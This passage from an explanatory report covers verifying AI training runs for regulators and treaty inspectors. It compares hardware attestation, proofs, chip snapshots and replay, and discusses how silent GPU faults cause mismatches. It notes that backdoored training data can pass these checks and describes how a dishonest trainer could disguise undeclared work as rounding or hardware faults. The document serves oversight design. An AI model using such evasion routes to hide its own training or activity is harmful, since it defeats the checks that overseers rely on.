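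Chantasantitam and colleagues used an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU for PAL*M, their system for attesting training. The signed statement covers the software, the data, the model's design, the training settings, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the finished weights. It also includes the GPU's report on its own firmware and settings. The virtual machine sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU before training starts.

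The auditor compares the GPU's report with reference values for approved firmware. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that a match shows the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA chip in confidential mode and in the expected state. The report doesn't cover what the GPU calculates.

The signature is quite good evidence of which code ran, since any change to the virtual machine's software would change its hash. Someone could alter the data files on disk after they were hashed, so PAL*M hashes each record as the program loads it.

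Training usually reads records in random order, so PAL*M turns each record's hash into a number and multiplies these numbers modulo a large prime, which gives the same result in any order. For example, if three records have the values 3, 5 and 7 and the prime is 11, the product is 105 and the result is the remainder, 6. PAL*M includes each record's position in the dataset when it computes the hash, so swapping two records on disk changes the result.

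This product doesn't show the order in which the model saw the data, so an auditor who wants to replay the run needs to get that order from the training transcript.

### What attested training costs

Chantasantitam and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and fine-tuned three larger models with LoRA, the largest being Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights. They report that PAL*M adds less than 11% overhead to common operations. This excludes the overhead of confidential computing itself, because they compared PAL*M with the same protected machine running without PAL*M's hashing.

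Calculating statistics for a large collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332 when PAL*M hashed each record as the program read it. When the whole dataset fitted into protected memory, PAL*M could hash it once, and the overhead almost disappeared. Producing the signed statements took about a second.

PAL*M ran on a single GPU. A large run would need statements from thousands of machines, and new ones after any restart. The trainer could link these by showing that the checkpoint hash at the end of one statement matches the one at the start of the next. Chantasantitam and colleagues describe such chains for different stages of a model's life, such as fine-tuning and use.

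Liu and Sharma's system signs a log of every training step without special hardware. It multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the result, which is faster than hashing every weight. It also replays a random 1% of the steps while training continues. For a model with two billion weights on two GPUs, training took at most 19% longer. The program that signs the log runs on the trainer's own computer, and Liu and Sharma scramble its code to protect it. A trainer who unscrambled the code could sign a false log.

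### Linking chips to a run

A signed log covers only the work that the trainer puts in it, so some proposals would use hardware to record what the chips do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a secure processor next to each AI chip that saves snapshots of the chip's memory. An auditor could later compare the snapshots with what the trainer says the chip was doing.

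In training, a snapshot would include some of the model's weights. The processor would hash those weights at a random moment, add the time and the chip's identity, and sign the record. The trainer would then have to show which step of the declared run the weights came from. With tensor or pipeline parallelism, each chip holds only part of the model, so the trainer would also need to record which part.

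If an undeclared run used 10% of a cluster's chip time, 29 random snapshots would have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The trainer would then have signed weights that don't fit anywhere in the declared run.

Nondeterminism can prevent an honest trainer from matching a snapshot's hash. Suppose the processor takes a snapshot at step 5,040, but the trainer saved checkpoints only at steps 5,000 and 5,100. To explain the snapshot, the trainer has to replay 40 steps from the first checkpoint and get exactly the same bits, which won't happen if the replay rounds differently. Saving the weights instead of a hash would make it possible to accept small rounding differences, but it would take far more storage and reveal more to whoever holds the weights.

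Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think security features inside chips could eventually show more about how chips are used than any other method. But they point to unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers, and warn that owners might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough. Physical access to a machine gives attackers more ways to attack it, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

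### What a silent fault does to a proof

In the one-weight example, suppose a faulty chip gets 10,975 instead of 10,875 when it multiplies 87 by 125. The gradient becomes 109 instead of 108, with a remainder of 75. The equation is now 87 × 125 = 100 × 109 + 75, which is false, so the trainer can't produce a valid proof.

The trainer can find this out before the auditor does, because checking a proof usually takes less than a few seconds. If the trainer proves each step during the run, as in Kaizen, it only has to repeat one step. If it waits until the end of the run, it also has to redo every step after the fault, because those steps all started from the wrong weights.

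A fault in the chip that calculates the proof similarly makes the proof fail, and the trainer tries again on another chip. An honest trainer with defective chips therefore loses time but never has to explain a mismatch. The exception is a fault that changes the data before the trainer commits to it, because the proof would then be valid for the corrupted data.

The sampling method of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues doesn't have this advantage, because the trainer publishes hashes during the run and proves steps only when challenged. If a GPU got one value wrong in a matrix with 33 million entries, the auditor's 4,605 samples would almost certainly miss it. But when the trainer reruns the step on a working GPU, the matrix's hash no longer matches the published one. The trainer then can't link any sampled value to the published hash, so it fails the challenge even though it did nothing wrong.

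Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list silent hardware errors as an open problem, since a dishonest trainer could blame its changes on them. They expect 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of ten million GPU-hours, based on 2021 studies of CPUs rather than GPUs. At ByteDance's rate, the same run would have about five detected incidents. If each affected only one of the run's 100,000 steps, the chance of an error in any of the ten fully proved steps would be about 0.05%. The chance would be much higher if a faulty GPU kept making errors for thousands of steps.

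### What a silent fault does to a signature

Attested hardware can sign an accurate record of the right program producing a wrong result. If a GPU multiplied two numbers incorrectly, PAL*M would still hash the resulting weights and the processor would still sign them.

Designs that repeat some of the work, such as Ge and colleagues' random checks of a GPU's gradients, are an exception. They could catch a GPU fault if the error was large enough and happened in a checked step.

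A signature can still help an honest trainer whose run doesn't replay correctly. If trusted hardware signed the code and data for the disputed segment, the auditor has good reason to think the trainer didn't add undeclared documents there. The remaining explanations for the mismatch are a miscalculation, nondeterminism, or an attack on the trusted hardware. Signing a statement at every checkpoint would help, because a single signature for the whole run is harder to link to a particular segment.

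A hardware signature remains valid even when training is nondeterministic. If a trainer runs the same attested job twice and gets slightly different weights, the hardware signs two different hashes, and both records are accurate. The difference matters only when someone tries to reproduce one of the results.

### Harmful data and undeclared runs

Neither method shows that the declared data were harmless. A trainer could commit to a dataset that contains a backdoor, train on it exactly as declared, and get a valid proof or signature.

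The trainer could prove some facts about the data separately. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which the trainer first proves the training and then answers an auditor's questions with further proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest proving that a public classifier flags less than a certain share of the data. These checks depend on the quality of the questions or the classifier, so innocent-looking documents that plant a backdoor would probably pass.

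A valid proof also doesn't rule out other runs. The trainer might have trained ten models and proved the training of only the one it released, or trained another model in a different data centre. As with replay, the auditor still has to check where the starting weights came from.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would put devices on the network between machines to count gradient exchanges, which should reveal extra steps on the monitored cluster. Baker and colleagues divide the problem of undeclared computing into two tasks, accounting for all the work done in known data centres and making sure there are no hidden ones. Proofs and signatures can help with the first task, but a hidden data centre wouldn't produce any for an auditor to check.

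## How should a regulator or treaty inspector treat a mismatch?

A mismatch is a reason to investigate but not proof of cheating, because an honest run on 100,000 GPUs could easily produce one. How serious it is depends on the rule the inspector is checking. One mismatched step hardly matters if the rule limits total compute, but it matters a great deal if the trainer has to show that nobody secretly added a few documents to the training data.

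### Proposals for inspection

Current plans for inspecting training runs draw heavily on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit. It is meant for governments that want to enforce rules at home or check each other's compliance with a treaty. Inspectors would match snapshots of the chips' memory to the trainers' transcripts and replay parts of those transcripts. Governments would track chips so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

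Shavit expected hardware noise to make repeated runs diverge, and so called for a test that honest transcripts pass with high probability. Inspectors might need a separate trusted cluster for each type of chip to avoid having to reproduce results across different hardware. A failed check would lead to an investigation.

Two later reports develop the idea for rival states such as the United States and China. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought trainers could start keeping registries of transcripts within a year. They rated replay in a mutually trusted data centre as moderately feasible and estimated it would take one to five years to develop. But the data centre would hold model weights and code, which a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

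Baker and colleagues describe how the two sides could share such a building, with the inspector supplying, securing and operating the chips while the trainer's side supervises their use and controls what information leaves. In the strictest version, the only information released is whether the trainer complied.

An inspector who learns only that the results didn't match can't tell a faulty chip from undeclared data. The inspector needs to know at least which operation went wrong and what the wrong numbers looked like. Baker and colleagues suggest releasing more information as an investigation escalates. The two sides should probably agree on what extra information will be released before the first inspection, since a trainer accused of cheating has a reason to refuse.

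In the same report, Baker and colleagues say that an inspector can either remove each source of nondeterminism, perhaps at significant cost, or measure the variation and allow for it. They don't think this needs major research, and they expect that pilot programmes may settle the remaining difficulties. However, their detailed analysis covers finished models, and for training they rely on the small experiments by Choi and colleagues. OPEN-1B and CertiSum have since shown that exact training is possible, but only at much lower speed or on a few GPUs.

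The report's view of hardware faults looks too optimistic for training. It calls such errors "very rare" and cites two studies of memory errors, which found up to 1 and up to 30 errors per billion device-hours. ByteDance's 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours come to about 510 per billion, at least 17 times as many. The memory studies also counted a different kind of fault, one that error-correcting codes usually repair. The report's remedy of repeating any calculation that gives a large discrepancy still makes sense, but inspectors would need it much more often.

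### Accounting for the rest of the compute

Replay can confirm the runs that a trainer declares. To rule out other runs, inspectors would also use compute accounting, which compares the chip-hours available in a data centre with the chip-hours that declared work can explain. Baker and colleagues give this formula for one version:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation),

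where utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that a well-run job should reach.

Suppose a trainer's chips ran at 40% of peak speed, but the inspector assumes a skilled trainer would reach 50%. The declared work then accounts for only 80% of the chip-hours. In a run of 216 million GPU-hours, 43 million would be unaccounted for, about twice what Meta's cluster used in 54 days of training Llama 3. The inspector could assume a lower speed, but a trainer with more efficient software could then use the spare hours for an undeclared run. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest trainers reach the assumed speed.

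Scher and Thiergart also point out that a run declared at 10²⁵ operations might really have used 1.5 × 10²⁵, because trainers can save memory by recalculating results instead of storing them. A trainer could therefore claim to have repeated work and use the time for something else. Power meters could help, as could comparing a chip's power use over time with the pattern expected from the declared job, but both need further development.

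*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that inspectors who can verify nearly all the work in a data centre can rule out a large forbidden run there. This doesn't rule out a run in other data centres, and Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that developers could spread a frontier-scale run over scattered hardware to avoid registration and monitoring.

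Some checks avoid replay. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. The pods could still generate text for users but couldn't exchange gradients quickly enough for ordinary large-scale training. Inspectors could verify the wiring with cameras and visits, so neither rounding nor a faulty chip would affect the result. Better distributed training methods could eventually defeat this check.

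### Which claims need exact bits?

| Claim | Effect of a few miscalculated steps | Does the inspector need exact bits? |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute stayed below a limit | None | No |
| The model has a certain number of weights | None | No |
| About a fifth of the training text was code | Negligible | No |
| The trainer didn't use a named dataset | Depends on the size of the dataset | Only if the dataset is small |
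| Nobody inserted a few extra examples | Each one could conceal an insertion | Yes, at every step |

A wrong multiplication takes as long as a right one, so faults barely affect a claim about total compute, except through the time lost to restarts and discarded steps, which the trainer has to log. The inspector can use approximate replay to confirm that the declared steps took place. The uncertainty about utilisation will be far larger than any effect of rounding.

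The inspector can check the model's size by counting the weights in a checkpoint. It is harder to confirm that the checkpoint belongs to the declared run and that the company uses the same model in its products.

A false account of the broad data mixture involves a lot of text, so the replay and memorisation tests of Choi and colleagues can detect it without reproducing the run bit for bit. A few miscalculated steps in a whole run would have little effect on either test.

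An inspector who has a copy of a named dataset, such as a collection of virology papers, can check whether a trainer avoided it by searching the committed training data. A search for exact matches would miss paraphrased papers. The inspector can also test whether the model has memorised passages from the collection, and use replay to look for undeclared data. Approximate replay may be enough to detect the papers if they made up several percent of a segment, but the effect of only a hundred papers could be smaller than the tolerance.

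An inspector can confirm that nobody inserted a few examples into the run only if every step matches exactly, because any unchecked or mismatched step could have included them. The inspector would also have to look for harmful examples in the declared data.

Inspectors can check some rules without replaying any training. Baker and colleagues note that a cap on how much AI computing power a country owns doesn't depend on what the chips do, so inspectors would only have to confirm that there are no hidden clusters.

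### An honest run on 100,000 GPUs

A run on 100,000 GPUs for 90 days uses 216 million GPU-hours. At ByteDance's detected rate, that is about 111 incidents of silent data corruption. Suppose each leaves one wrong step in a run of 100,000 steps, and an inspector replays 300 steps chosen at random. The chance of hitting at least one wrong step is

1 − (1 − 111/100,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 28%.

More than a quarter of honest trainers would therefore face at least one mismatch.

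This calculation assumes that the rate per GPU is the same as in ByteDance's clusters, that the inspector can reproduce healthy steps exactly, and that each incident spoils only one step. The statistical uncertainty in ByteDance's rate alone gives a range of 65 to 180 incidents, or a chance of 18% to 42%. A faulty GPU that stays in the cluster could spoil thousands of steps.

With a checkpoint only every 100 steps, the inspector would more naturally replay whole segments, and any of the 100 steps in a segment could be wrong. An inspector who replayed 29 segments would have a 96% chance of finding at least one mismatch.

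The most doubtful assumption is that the trainer leaves all 111 wrong steps in the run. Trainers normally redo the affected steps when they detect a fault, so the wrong steps that remain mostly come from undetected faults. Nobody knows how common those are. ByteDance's follow-up checks found one faulty GPU that its detector had missed for every 13 it had caught. If that ratio applied here, about nine wrong steps would remain, but the true number could be much higher.

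| Wrong steps left in the run | Chance of a mismatch in 300 single steps | Chance of a mismatch in 29 segments of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3% | 23% |
| 111 | 28% | 96% |
| 1,110 | 96% | Over 99% |

The table assumes the wrong steps are scattered at random. If one bad GPU caused most of them within a few days, fewer segments would be affected, but the inspector might find several mismatches close together.

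### Investigating a mismatch

Baker and colleagues list general responses to ambiguous evidence, starting with a request for clarification. What researchers know about defective GPUs suggests a more specific procedure for a failed replay:

1. Replay the step on several machines, preferably in different data centres. If the replays disagree with each other, the inspector has a faulty machine or a nondeterministic program and can't yet blame the trainer.
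2. If the replays agree with each other but not with the record, find the first operation that differs. Check its inputs against the committed data, code and layout. No hardware fault explains a batch that was already wrong when the trainer published its hash.
3. Compare the wrong numbers with known hardware faults.
4. Identify the GPU that did the calculation and test it.
5. Check whether the trainer had logged the fault before the inspector chose which steps to replay.

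The second step should include checking the record for mistakes. Cankaya shows that when a trained model runs without atomic additions, its rounding errors can identify the chip model, software version and batch size. If an inspector reproduces the recorded bits by switching to another library version, the chip was probably fine and the trainer recorded the wrong version. The wrong entry may be an honest mistake, or the trainer may have changed the software to hide extra work.

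Cankaya also wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and predicts every bit of a model's forward pass on several types of NVIDIA GPU. A similar tool for the backward pass would let an inspector recalculate a disputed operation without trusting any GPU. It would be far too slow for a whole run but probably practical for one operation.

The pattern of errors can be useful evidence in the third step. In NVIDIA's simulation, half of the wrong values were zeros, and errors tended to recur at regular intervals. An extra gradient from undeclared documents would instead make small changes to a large share of the values. The inspector has to make this comparison at the first wrong operation, because later operations spread the error and obscure the pattern. A dishonest trainer could imitate a hardware fault, but would have to achieve its aim with a few oddly placed wrong numbers. That is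 probably much harder than adding a gradient, although nobody seems to have tested it.

The fourth step is possible only if the trainer records which GPU did which work and keeps any GPU it removes. The inspector can then repeat the disputed operation on the suspect GPU, with the same kernel and inputs. If the GPU makes the same kind of error, the trainer's explanation becomes much more credible. The test isn't conclusive, because a dishonest trainer could keep a defective GPU in the cluster on purpose and blame it for other changes.

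A GPU that passes the test may still be defective. An inspector checking the ByteDance GPU that made about two errors in a billion matrix multiplications would need to test it continuously for 17 days, at a millisecond per attempt, to have a 95% chance of seeing an error.

The fifth step requires the trainer to have published hashes of its fault log during the run. To guard against false entries, the inspector should also replay some of the steps logged as faulty. The total number of logged faults is informative too, because a trainer who reported 2,000 incidents in this run, instead of about 111, would have to explain why its chips were so much worse than ByteDance's.

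If the cause is still unclear, the inspector can replay nearby steps and other work done by the same GPU. A domestic regulator may also be able to demand the machine and question the engineers who repaired it. A treaty inspector usually needs the other government's cooperation, so Baker and colleagues recommend a standing commission of experts where the two sides can discuss such cases. Baker and colleagues would also let inspectors check a suspicious area more intensively and, in extreme cases, demand that clusters shut down during the investigation. A shutdown would be very expensive for an honest trainer, so one mismatched multiplication shouldn't be enough to trigger it.

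### How many unexplained mismatches to allow

Some mismatches in honest runs will remain unexplained, so the rules must allow some, but each extra mismatch they allow makes cheating easier. The table compares an honest run with 111 unexplained wrong steps and a dishonest run in which 1,000 of the 100,000 steps are false. The inspector replays 300 random steps of each.

| Unexplained mismatches allowed | Chance that the honest run fails | Chance of catching the dishonest run |
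|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 95% |
| 1 | 4% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 58% |
| 5 | Almost none | 8% |

Allowing five mismatches would make the inspection almost useless. Allowing two could work if the inspector checked 630 steps instead of 300. The inspector would then again catch the dishonest run 95% of the time, and the honest run would fail about 3% of the time.

The two sides should agree on how many mismatches to allow before the run starts, because published fault rates vary so much that a trainer could later find one to excuse almost any number. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 errors per ten million GPU-hours, which would mean 2,160 to 21,600 in this run. A trainer who cited that range after failing an audit might explain away a fifth of all steps. A hostile inspector could choose the lowest published rate and treat a single mismatch as proof of guilt.

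The allowance should also depend on the claim being checked. A few unexplained steps don't undermine a finding about total compute. If the trainer claims that nobody inserted a few examples, one unexplained step leaves that claim unproven, though it doesn't show that the trainer lied.

### How much room is left for excuses?

Cankaya worries about trainers who comply only when they expect inspectors to catch a violation. Such a trainer benefits from any noise that an inspector has to tolerate. The trainer could alter the software, run extra calculations on a monitored machine, and blame the small differences on rounding. A state might go further and arrange for defective GPUs, repair records that match, and staff who support the story.

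But the trainer has to make each excuse fit the records by naming a GPU that was in the cluster at the time, had the right share of the work and fails in the right way. If a trainer falsified 1,000 steps, a typical inspection of 300 steps would include about three that needed such an excuse, and the trainer wouldn't know in advance which three. Preparing evidence for all 1,000 would involve more machines and more people, any of whom might talk to an inspector. Baker and colleagues recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes partly because these can expose attempts to defeat technical checks.

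Fault records and repeated replay therefore seem to make it hard for a trainer who has falsified a substantial part of a run to explain away the mismatches. They do much less against a trainer who changes one step, because an inspection of 300 steps would find that step only 0.3% of the time. That trainer would rarely have a mismatch to explain, even if every chip worked perfectly.
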